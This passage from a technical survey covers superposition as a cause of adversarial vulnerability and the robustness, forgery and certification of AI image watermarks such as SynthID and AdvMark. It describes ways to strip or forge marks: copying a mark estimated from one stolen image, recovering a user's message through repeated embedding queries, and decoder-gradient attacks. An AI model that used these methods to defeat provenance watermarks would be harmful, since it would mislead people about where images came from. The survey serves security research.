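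The increase under PGD could also come partly from the SAE. PGD can push activations far outside the range on which the SAE was trained, and an SAE may need many latents to approximate an unfamiliar vector. Some evidence suggests that the latents do capture the attack's effect. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. The attacks had reduced accuracy to zero, and the replacement raised it to only 1% or 2% at three of the layers tested and to 11% at the last. The SAE therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work, but this doesn't show that each latent corresponds to a feature the network uses.

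### When adversarial training increases the number of features

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it often fails.

They also used SAEs but measured something different. For each latent i, they computed its share pᵢ of the total activation over many images, and they defined the effective number of features as

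$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models whose true superposition was known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

PGD training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original level in tasks with two classes, and lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. The effect also depended on the network's width. On MNIST, one-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity develops extra features as a defence,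 while one without it has to use fewer.

This is evidence against a universal rule, but it doesn't show that the robust networks had more interference. F depends on how evenly the latents share the activation, not on the angles between their directions, so a network could use more features and still arrange them to interfere less. The value of F also changes with the size of the SAE's dictionary, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

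Their result for deep layers and that of Gorton and Lewis support opposite conclusions, but both could be correct. The results come from different datasets, and a robust network could spread its activation over more latents while also being easier to reconstruct. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability. They consider it unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks in general, or whether it is necessary.

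### A formula for the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues avoided having to find hidden features by studying the last layer, where each class has a known direction. A network computes the score for class c as the inner product of its final representation with a class vector w_c. If there are more classes than dimensions, some class vectors must overlap.

In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computes the class scores. Because the labels come from a rule, the researchers could check that a successful attack hadn't changed the true label.

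If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, the ℓ2 change that most raises the score for class t relative to class s is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class moved the compressed representation in roughly the direction of that class's vector. The attack given by the formula therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between its class vector and w_t − w_s.

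Suppose a network has three classes in two dimensions, with class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). To change the network's prediction from class 1 to class 2, an attacker should change the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. A change of length ε then raises the score for class 2 relative to class 1 by 2ε, and half of that increase comes from class 3. If the third class vector were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attacker would not change the evidence for class 3 and could raise the relative score by only 1.41ε. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the difference comes entirely from how the class vectors are arranged.

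PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions. This match alone is weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD should roughly follow that gradient whether or not the class vectors overlap.

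The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class vector to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2:

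| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding matters much more in these tasks than the number of classes. Having more classes may make a task harder even without crowding, since there are more wrong classes to choose from. But robust accuracy in the table was 31.0% with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, compared with 92.0% with 5 classes in 5 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

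The experiments support the claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say they haven't shown that it is necessary. They expect it to be the main cause where capacity is tight and possibly a secondary one elsewhere.

### How shared geometry explains transfer

Rotating all the directions in a layer together changes the weights but not how much the directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their networks related by such a rotation have the same best attacks on the input. Attacks should therefore transfer between networks that arrange their features in the same way.

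Whether two networks arrange their features the same way depends on which features tend to appear together in the data. A network benefits from keeping such features at right angles, because they would otherwise interfere often. If the features appear independently, many arrangements work equally well, and each training run ends up with a different one.

The researchers trained networks on three kinds of data and tested whether attacks on one network transferred to another that differed only in its random starting weights. When the evidence for all classes was independent, 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together, 33% transferred. In the last dataset, the classes formed a ring and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together. This almost completely determined how the networks arranged their features, and 98% of attacks transferred.

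This account of transfer is more specific than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute it to fragile patterns that different networks learn from similar data. Under this account, two networks could use the same features and still not share attacks if they arranged those features differently. But the transfer rates come from small linear networks with identical architectures, whereas real attacks also transfer between very different networks.

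The account also has to explain why networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on attacked images, which looked mislabelled, learned to classify ordinary photographs. If an attack only activates unrelated features that happen to overlap with "frog", a new network trained on the attacked images shouldn't learn anything about real frogs. For the account to explain the result, the overlapping features would have to be ones that frogs often have.

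### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs and placed a narrow layer just before the class scores. Its width m determined how much the ten CIFAR-10 class vectors had to overlap.

For each successful attack, they estimated how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards every class. They compared this with the overlap between each class vector and w_t − w_s, leaving out the original and target classes. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the average correlation, along with accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur:

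| Width m | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation also fell on three other datasets, though less steeply on CIFAR-100 (from 0.61 to 0.34), and in two other architectures.

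Geometry partly explains the high correlation at a width of 2. To first order, a perturbation changes each class's score by the inner product of the class's vector and the resulting shift in the narrow layer. In two dimensions, a shift that turns a truck into a car can't point far from the difference between their class vectors, which largely determines its effect on the other eight classes. The correlation describes how an attack's side effects spread over the classes, not how easy the network is to fool.

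Accuracy under PGD does measure this, but it rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% when the layer was widened from 2 to 10 dimensions, which cut the average overlap to a fifth. As a share of the images classified correctly without an attack, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from low capacity in general, because accuracy on corrupted images rises along with clean accuracy. But the same figures imply that overlap between class vectors in the last layer isn't the main reason these transformers are fragile. If superposition is responsible, it must be mostly in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change.

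Networks can develop overlapping class vectors even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with a 384-dimensional representation. As they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability. A stronger test would check whether robust accuracy falls as weight decay rises while clean accuracy stays the same.

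### What would test the cause in real networks?

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not intervene on superposition in a real network. They could make a network more robust and look for changes in its SAE, but they couldn't reduce superposition and test whether the network became more robust.

Researchers could move Stevinson and colleagues' narrow layer to earlier parts of the network. They could keep the rest of the architecture and the training data the same, vary the width of one layer at a time, and compare networks with equal clean accuracy. If superposition in that layer causes the vulnerability, robust accuracy should rise with the width under both AutoAttack and PGD. A wider layer may learn more features, which would complicate the test, so researchers would also have to measure the number of features per dimension.

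Researchers could also change the overlaps directly. In a trained network, they could choose a feature that attacks often target and edit the weights so that it no longer overlaps with the features the attacks use. If the network keeps all its features but an attacker needs a larger perturbation, the overlaps were at least part of the cause. As a control, researchers could remove the same number of randomly chosen overlaps. Restoring overlaps in an adversarially trained network should make it vulnerable again.

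The geometric account of transfer is easier to test. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the narrow layer, its class vectors were evenly spaced, but their order was random and differed between training runs. If shared geometry in the last layer explains transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between networks from different runs.

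Changing how features overlap in the middle of a network requires knowing what those features are, and SAEs don't yet identify them reliably. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE can split one feature into several latents. They also cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard tests.

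## Can robust features and adversarial training make an image watermark last?

An invisible watermark is a small change to an image that carries a message, such as the name of the company whose AI model generated the image. Like an adversarial example, it changes a network's output without changing what people see. But a watermark also has to keep working after people compress, crop or deliberately attack the image.

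### How a learned watermark works

Most recent watermarks use two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and a message m of n bits, and returns a marked image that should look the same. The decoder takes an image and returns n bits, without access to the original. Bit accuracy is the share of these bits that match m. An image passes as marked if its bit accuracy exceeds a threshold (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*).

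An unmarked image matches about half the bits by chance, so a bit accuracy of 50% means the message is gone. If every bit were a fair coin flip and detection required 75% of the bits to match, an unmarked image would pass as watermarked about once in 380 times with a 30-bit message, but only about three times in ten million with 100 bits. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, point out that real decoders' bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips. They set the threshold for SynthID-Image, Google's watermark, by running the decoder on real unmarked images.

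### PSNR and the norms

Researchers usually measure how visible a watermark is by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For a change δ to an image with d pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Each 20 dB increase in PSNR means the change to the image is ten times smaller. Changing every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 dB for an image of any size. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives about 41 dB. On a 256×256 colour image, which has 64 times as many pixel values, an ℓ2 change eight times as large gives the same PSNR.

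PSNR is the ℓ2 norm adjusted for image size, so it is an equally poor guide to what people notice. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each of several watermarks. Two scored well on PSNR and similar measures, but people often saw flaws in images marked with them.

### Writing a message by optimisation

A watermark doesn't need an encoder network. The owner can take a fixed decoder and search for a small change that makes it output the message:

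$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(\mathrm{Dec}(x+\delta),\, m\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordinary pretrained network as part of the decoder. Each bit of the message is the sign of the inner product between the network's representation of the image and a secret direction. To embed a message, the method changes the pixels until the decoder outputs it, which is the same problem a targeted attack on a classifier solves with a wrong class in place of the message. The method runs 100 steps of gradient descent on the pixels. In most steps it first rotates, crops, resizes or blurs the image at random, so that the message will survive such edits.

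A linear decoder shows what this kind of mark can and can't withstand. Suppose it reads 36 bits directly from the pixels, using 36 secret directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and ignore what the original image adds to each reading. On a 256 × 256 colour image, a mark at 40 dB has a length of 4.4 and moves each reading by 4.4/√36, or 0.74. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value is ten times as long as the mark, but it moves each reading by only about 0.1, so the message survives easily.

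An attacker who knows the directions can do far more damage than heavy noise with a much smaller change. Pushing half of the readings just past zero lowers bit accuracy to 50% and takes a change of length 0.74 × √18, or 3.1, which is smaller than the mark itself. Surviving heavy noise is therefore weak evidence that a mark would survive an attacker who has the decoder.

### A decoder with random weights

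In *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) use an untrained decoder because, they argue, trained decoders resist only the distortions seen in training. To show this, they split the pixels into two groups and trained watermarking networks with noise on the first group only. Deeper decoders made fewer errors under noise on the first group but more under noise on the second. Drawing on Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis, they argue that small disturbances grow from layer to layer and that training cancels this growth only for familiar disturbances.

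Their own decoder has a depth of only three and gets its weights from a random number generator, so the owner only has to store the seed. The first operation averages the pixels in small blocks. With 4×4 blocks, this divides independent pixel noise by four. The averaging also removes much of the fine detail that blurring and JPEG compression would alter, which forces the mark into coarser patterns.

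To write a message, an optimiser changes the image to minimise the decoder's error plus a penalty on the squared ℓ2 length of the change. It stops after 25 rounds, or earlier if the decoder outputs the right message and the loss has settled. This takes about 0.9 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.1 for a trained encoder.

With 36-bit messages in 256 × 256 images, the marks had a PSNR of 38.6 dB, and the random decoder made no errors on undistorted images. After moderate Gaussian blur it made almost none, while two leading trained methods, MBRS and FIN, got about 10% and 30% of the bits wrong. Those two did better under JPEG compression, which they had trained on. In a separate test, the random decoder had an error rate of 27.7% after a shift in hue, compared with 6.0% for DADW, a method that trains against distortions produced by another network.

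Li, Tan and colleagues also made the random decoder deeper:

| Depth | PSNR of the mark | Bit errors after JPEG | Bit errors after blur | Bit errors after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.6 dB | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 42.6 dB | 13.3% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 48.1 dB | 30.7% | 34.8% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 51.6 dB | 39.5% | 42.7% | 23.0% |

A deeper decoder is easier to fool, so the optimiser can write the message with a smaller change, but ordinary editing then destroys the message more easily. In this table, however, mark size varies along with decoder depth. The mark at depth 6 is about 4.5 times smaller than the one at depth 3, and a fainter mark should be more fragile with any decoder. A fairer comparison would give every decoder a mark of the same PSNR.

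The tests covered twelve kinds of distortion but no attack that uses the decoder's gradient. Anyone who obtained the seed could rebuild the decoder and run the same optimisation with a different message. The owner can write messages with small changes to the image, which suggests that this attack would work.

### Training on distortions and training on attacks

The more common approach trains the encoder and decoder together and distorts each marked image before the decoder receives it. HiDDeN (2018) introduced this with distortions such as Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. StegaStamp (2020) added changes of perspective and other effects of printing and photographing an image. Both minimise the average error over random distortions τ:

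$$\min_{\mathrm{Enc},\,\mathrm{Dec}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,m,\tau}\, L\Big(\mathrm{Dec}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Enc}(x,m))\big),\, m\Big)$$

Adversarial training replaces the average over τ with the worst case within a budget.

Watermarks trained to withstand distortions still fail under some everyday edits. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark with 34 attacks, found that many otherwise robust watermarks fail when the image is rotated by anything other than a right angle. Rotation moves nearly every pixel, so the watermark's pattern is no longer where the decoder checks for it.

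Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, trained against worst-case changes. They found that adversarially training the encoder and decoder together made MBRS more robust but lowered its bit accuracy on unattacked images to 94%. Their method, AdvMark, mostly trains the encoder instead, so that it produces images on which the existing decoder is hard to fool. In training, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 20/255 and tries to lower bit accuracy to 50%. The target is not 0% because the owner could recover the message by flipping every bit back. After every ten encoder updates, the decoder gets one update if bit accuracy under attack is still below 95%.

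A second stage adjusts each marked image directly to withstand distortions and regeneration, in which a diffusion model adds noise to the image and then redraws it. These are the results on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, where WEvade is an attack that uses the decoder's gradient:

| Method | PSNR | Bit accuracy, no attack | After JPEG | After regeneration | Under WEvade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
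| HiDDeN | 30.3 dB | 88% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| StegaStamp | 29.8 dB | 92% | 94% | 71% | 79% |
| MBRS | 32.1 dB | 93% | 98% | 70% | 82% |
| AdvMark | 37.0 dB | 100% | 99% | 87% | 98% |
| AdvMark without the first stage | 34.7 dB | – | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| AdvMark without the second stage | 36.7 dB | – | 88% | 54% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues retrained the first three methods on all the attacks jointly, so the comparison is fairer than one with the original networks. The last two rows show that each stage protects against different threats. Adversarial training provides nearly all the protection against WEvade but does not protect the mark against regeneration. Strengthening the mark also helps but makes it more visible. Increasing the strength of MBRS raised its accuracy under WEvade from 72% to 89% but lowered its PSNR from 38.0 to 28.1 dB.

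AdvMark's 98% can't be its true worst-case accuracy, though. The original photograph doesn't depend on the randomly chosen message, so the decoder's output for it matches only half of the message's bits on average. At 37 dB, the mark typically changes a pixel value by about 3.6/255. The attacker may change it by up to 20/255, which is enough to undo almost the whole mark. A successful attack therefore almost certainly exists for most images, but WEvade failed to find it, just as PGD fails against classifiers that mask their gradients.

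Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that only queries the decoder. It starts from an image that already evades detection and moves it closer to the marked one, so it always succeeds, and a defence can only increase the visible damage it leaves. Against AdvMark, the attack degraded the image considerably. Adversarial training can therefore make removal more damaging to the image, but the experiments don't show that it makes removal impossible.

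### Robust marks are easier to copy

An attacker may want to forge a mark instead of removing it, for example to make a real photograph look AI-generated or to attribute an image to someone who didn't make it. Zhang and colleagues found that training for robustness can make forgery easier. They assume that each user puts the same secret message in all their images. The attacker takes one of these images, estimates the mark by subtracting a smoothed copy from the original, and adds the estimate to another picture.

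The attacker can also recover the message itself with access to the embedding service. They submit a clean image twice, with messages that differ in one bit, and keep the bit whose mark looks more like the stolen one. Repeating this for each bit of a 100-bit message takes fewer than 200 requests. These are the bit accuracies for both attacks, using a single stolen image, with and without the usual training on distortions:

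| Watermark and photographs | Forged mark: without | Forged mark: with | Recovered message: without | Recovered message: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 67.9% | 95.4% | 83% | 97% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83.3% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 53.3% | 62.9% | 63% | 66% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55.2% | 68.9% | 67% | 69% |

A decoder that has learned to find a message despite heavy disturbance can also find it when the mark is placed on a different picture. Zhang and colleagues add that robust encoders put more of the message into the mark. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) also found that strengthened watermarks leave similar patterns in different images.

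Stronger marks are easier to copy, which could explain part of the effect but not all of it. When Zhang and colleagues trained StegaStamp on faces with slight geometric distortions, the mark became less visible (PSNR rose from 31.4 to 33.3 dB), yet forged bit accuracy rose from 83.3% to 91.6%.

A proposed extra loss term discourages the mark from carrying the message by itself. For networks trained on distortions, it lowered the average accuracy of recovered messages from 82.5% to 72.5%, about the same as without robust training. It was much less effective against forgery. With 30 stolen images per user, forged marks on StegaStamp still had a bit accuracy of about 95%. These results cover only training on random distortions and noise, so it is unclear whether training on worst-case changes leaks as much.

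### Does it matter which features carry the mark?

The feature theories suggest that a mark written in non-robust features should be easy to lose. Robust features should hold a mark better, but they would be harder for the owner to write in. If no change within a budget can reverse a feature, the owner can't reverse it within that budget either. Engstrom and colleagues found this obstacle when they tried to change a robust network's representation with small perturbations.

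The owner's main advantage is that most damage isn't aimed at the mark. A useful feature for watermarking would respond strongly to one carefully chosen change but hardly at all to compression, blur or cropping. Fernandez and colleagues looked for such features in self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Their network, trained with a method called DINO, learned to give differently cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of an image similar representations. They compared it with a classifier of the same architecture, a ResNet-50, using marks at 40 dB and a threshold that should accept one unmarked image in a million. The table gives the share of marked images they detected:

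| Edit | Self-supervised network | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | 97% | 54% |
| Blur | 99% | 4% |
| Change of hue | 100% | 46% |
| JPEG compression | 81% | 20% |
| Screenshot | 76% | 18% |

The two marks were equally strong, so the choice of features matters. Part of the gain arises because the self-supervised network had trained on blur and colour changes and the classifier hadn't. But the gap is also large for JPEG compression and screenshots, which neither network had trained on.

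This doesn't test the prediction about robust and non-robust features. Stability under blur isn't the same as robustness to the worst small change, and Fernandez and colleagues tested neither an adversarially trained network nor an attack designed to remove the mark. The random decoders of different depths are closer to a test, since the decoders that were easier to fool had more fragile marks, but those marks also differed in strength. There seems to be no direct test that embeds the same messages at the same PSNR using a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then compares how well the marks survive ordinary edits and PGD.

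Evidence on transfer is also mixed. If networks that learn to recognise the same mark relied on the same fragile patterns, an attack made on one should work on the others. *WAVES* (2024) trained substitute classifiers to tell marked images from unmarked ones and attacked those. The substitutes were accurate, but the attacks didn't transfer to StegaStamp's own decoder, possibly because it used different features. Chen and colleagues reduced StegaStamp's bit accuracy to 56% with the same general kind of attack, but they had retrained StegaStamp on their own set of attacks, so the two results concern different networks.

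### What Google claims for SynthID

SynthID-Image is the best-documented watermark in large-scale use. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked images after edits of random strength and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe setting. The next best method, WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. These are the developers' own measurements, and even the most severe edits were changes such as large crops, not changes optimised against the decoder.

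Detecting the mark is easier than recovering the whole message. SynthID-O carries 136 bits, and its average bit accuracy after random edits was 99.59%. If errors were independent, about 57% of messages would be recovered in full. The true share is probably higher because real errors tend to cluster in difficult images, as Fernandez and colleagues found with their own method. Redundant coding can also correct some errors.

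Gowal and colleagues claim much less about deliberate attacks. They call adversarial training for watermarks "largely unsolved" and perfect security impossible. They aim to make attacks impractical at scale for anyone without the weights of the decoder, which Google keeps private. They don't claim the mark would survive a determined attacker who had the weights. They also train the encoder to tie each mark to its image, so a copied mark is less likely to work on another image.

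According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, a Google spokesperson denied that a tool published by an outside developer could systematically remove SynthID watermarks. If someone finds a reliable attack, Google can retrain the decoder, but it can't change the watermarks in images people have already downloaded.

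## What can ℓ∞ and ℓ2 guarantees promise for a watermark?

AdvMark probably survived WEvade only because the attack was weak. A certificate would remove this kind of doubt, because it holds against every attack that changes the image by no more than a set amount. Researchers have proved such guarantees for watermarks in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but most ordinary edits change an image by more than the guarantees cover.

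### Removal and forgery

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal attacks, which change a marked image until the detector classifies it as unmarked, from forgery attacks, which change an unmarked image until the detector classifies it as marked.

A guarantee has to cover both removal and forgery, because either one is trivial to prevent alone. A decoder that returned the owner's message for every image would make removal impossible, but it would also flag every unmarked image. A decoder that never returned the message would make forgery impossible, but it would be useless for detecting the watermark.

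The two guarantees also limit each other. Suppose no change shorter than R₁ removes the mark from a marked image, and no change shorter than R₂ forges it on the original. On the straight line from the original to the marked image, the detector must output "unmarked" for the first stretch of length R₂ and "marked" for the last stretch of length R₁. The stretches can't overlap, so R₁ + R₂ is at most the length of the mark itself, in any norm. For a 128 × 128 colour image with a mark at 40 dB, the two ℓ2 radii add up to at most 2.2.

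A norm guarantee can't rule out copying a mark from one picture to another. If all marks have the same length, the copied mark is a longer change than any certificate against forgery can cover. Protection has to come from tying each mark to its image. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, tested this with their own watermark, SNW. A copied mark could deliver about 86 bits before they trained the networks against copying, and only 0.2 bits afterward. This is a good result, but it covers only one attack and doesn't prove that the watermark is secure.

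### Bits stored in the order of two pixel values

*Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) proves an ℓ∞ guarantee for a simple decoder. Each user of an image generator has a 100-bit message and a secret list of 100 pairs of pixel values. The decoder reads a 0 if the first value in a pair is at least as large as the second, and a 1 otherwise. To write the message, the method adjusts the generator's internal representation of the image over 700 optimisation steps. It aims to put every pair in the right order with a gap of at least 0.2, while an LPIPS penalty limits visible changes to the image.

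Suppose the two values of a pair are 100 and 112, so the bit is 1 and the gap is 12/255. The attacker's best move is to raise the first value and lower the second. If each moves by less than 6, the first stays below 106 and the second above it, so their order can't change. The bit therefore survives every ℓ∞ change smaller than 6/255. At exactly 6/255, both values can reach 106, and the decoder reads the tie as a 0.

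In general, the bit of pair i survives any change smaller than half its gap,

$$\Delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x_{a_i} - x_{b_i}|$$

If the pairs are sorted by Δ, smallest first, a change smaller than the k-th half-gap leaves pair k and all later pairs in order, so fewer than k bits can flip. Pautov and colleagues assign an image to a user if at most 25 or at least 75 of the 100 bits are wrong. The second range covers edits that reverse every pair, such as turning the picture into a negative. An image that starts with no errors therefore stays detectable under any change smaller than its 26th half-gap, which would be 6/255 if every gap were 12/255.

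The proof holds even if the attacker knows the secret pairs, but it depends on the image's actual gaps. When the researchers gave PGD the pairs and a budget of half the target gap, it flipped 6.4% of the bits, so some gaps were no larger than the target. The detector still recognised 99.3% of the images.

Pautov and colleagues don't prove a similar limit for forgery. The same arithmetic applies to an unmarked photograph, but its gaps need not be large. In a picture of clear sky whose values all lie within 4/255 of one another, someone who knew a user's pairs could write the whole message without changing any value by more than 3/255. Preventing this depends on keeping the pairs secret.

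An unmarked image can also match a user by chance. If its bits behave like fair coin flips, the probability that it matches a given user is about six in ten million. With 10,000 users, the number in the experiments, up to about 0.6% of unmarked images could match someone.

### Smoothing the decoder

Jiang and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to an existing decoder to get ℓ2 guarantees against both removal and forgery. They assume an attacker who knows everything, including the message and the networks' weights. Their detector makes 10,000 copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each, decodes them all, and takes the median bit accuracy.

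A change of length R shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. It can therefore move the median only as far as two percentiles of the original cloud:

$$\text{lower bound: the } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \text{ quantile}, \qquad \text{upper bound: the } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \text{ quantile}$$

For R = 0.2, these are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. Suppose the message has 30 bits and detection requires at least 25 to match. If only 2% of a marked image's noisy copies match fewer than 26 bits, no change shorter than 0.2 can bring the median below 26, so removal fails. If 98% of an unmarked image's noisy copies match at most 20 bits, no such change can bring the median above 20, so forgery fails.

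Smoothing each bit separately is also possible but gives weaker guarantees. Suppose every noisy copy has exactly three wrong bits out of 30, with the errors spread evenly across the bits. Each bit is then right in 90% of the copies, which certifies it up to a radius of 0.128. Beyond that radius, the separate certificates no longer rule out an attacker flipping all 30 bits at once. But every copy has a bit accuracy of 90%, so the quantiles still guarantee 90% at larger radii. In the experiments, smoothing the bit accuracy as a whole also worked best.

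Sampling limits the certified radius, however good the decoder is. Jiang and colleagues require 99.9% confidence, and at that level 10,000 copies can't establish anything about the worst 0.07% of the cloud. With σ = 0.1, this caps the radius at about 0.32. A million copies would raise the cap only to about 0.43. More noise would raise it in proportion, but with the same drawback as for classifiers. They found that an intermediate σ worked best.

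Adding Gaussian noise to the marked images while training the encoder and decoder also let many more marked images keep their certificates at a given radius, with almost the same image quality. The paper calls this adversarial training, although the noise is random rather than chosen to do harm.

The main drawback is that checking one image takes 10,000 runs of the decoder. That was too much computation for the tests with actual attacks, so the researchers used only 100 copies, which would cap a certificate at 0.15. Smoothing still helped in those tests. As JPEG compression became heavier, the ordinary decoder eventually missed 25% of marked images, while the smoothed one missed almost none.

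### How large are ordinary edits?

These are the sizes of some simple changes to a 128 × 128 colour image, the size that Jiang and colleagues used:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one step out of 255 | 1/255 | 0.87 |
| Random noise of up to 25 steps | 25/255 | about 12.5 |
| Brightness rises by 20 steps | 20/255 | 17.4 |
| The picture moves sideways by one pixel, where neighbouring values typically differ by 0.1 | up to 1 at sharp edges | about 22 |

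The smoothed decoder's maximum radius of 0.32 is smaller than every length in the table. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by less than half a step.

The pixel-pair guarantee of 6/255 covers the first row, but in the ℓ2 norm it is weaker than it appears. Reversing a pair with a gap of 12/255 takes an ℓ2 change of only 0.033, and reversing 26 separate pairs takes 0.17. The required change doesn't grow with image size, because the decoder reads only 200 values.

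An edit outside the certified region doesn't necessarily harm the mark. The smoothed decoder adds noise to its own copies, and that noise has a length of about 22, roughly 70 times the decoder's largest certified radius. The decoder can still read the message because the noise isn't aimed at the mark.

The pixel-pair mark can survive brightness changes and contrast increases far larger than the ℓ∞ guarantee covers, because the decoder measures which value in each pair is larger. Adding the same amount to every value preserves that order, and so does any increase in contrast, unless values reach the end of the scale. Bit errors stayed at about 0.2% under both edits.

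But the guarantee does not help against compression. After JPEG compression at quality 50, Pautov and colleagues' detector recognised only 45.2% of marked images. WOUAF, a watermark with no comparable guarantee, kept 96.7%, though its message was only 32 bits long. JPEG can change pixel values by more than half the gap between them, and it doesn't preserve their order.

### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

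Bounding the decoder's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can move per unit of ℓ2 change in the image, also gives a guarantee. If the output has to move by a distance D before the message changes, the attacker must change the image by at least D/L in ℓ2 norm.

Gesny and Giboulot estimated this constant for the main part of three neural decoders, averaging over 100 ImageNet images, and got 1,079 for PixelSeal, 595 for VideoSeal and 120 for TrustMark. For Broken Arrows, an older watermark that reads an image through a fixed wavelet transform, the constant is exactly 1 because the transform preserves distances. If the output had to move by 10, the bound would require an image change of length at least 10 for Broken Arrows but only 0.009 for PixelSeal.

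The constants aren't directly comparable, because D differs between systems. Multiplying all of a decoder's outputs by 10 would multiply its constant by 10 without making the decoder easier to attack. A decoder's final layer may also ignore the direction in which the output moves fastest. The three neural figures are slopes measured at sampled images, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound on the slope at every image the attacker can reach. These figures indicate that the guarantees would be weak, but they don't certify any radius.

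Gesny and Giboulot treat this problem separately from the theft of a secret key, which would let an attacker write any message in any image. They prove that one statistical method can't recover SNW's secret key from marked images, however many the attacker collects. The key doesn't limit the decoder's slope, so it gives no norm guarantee.

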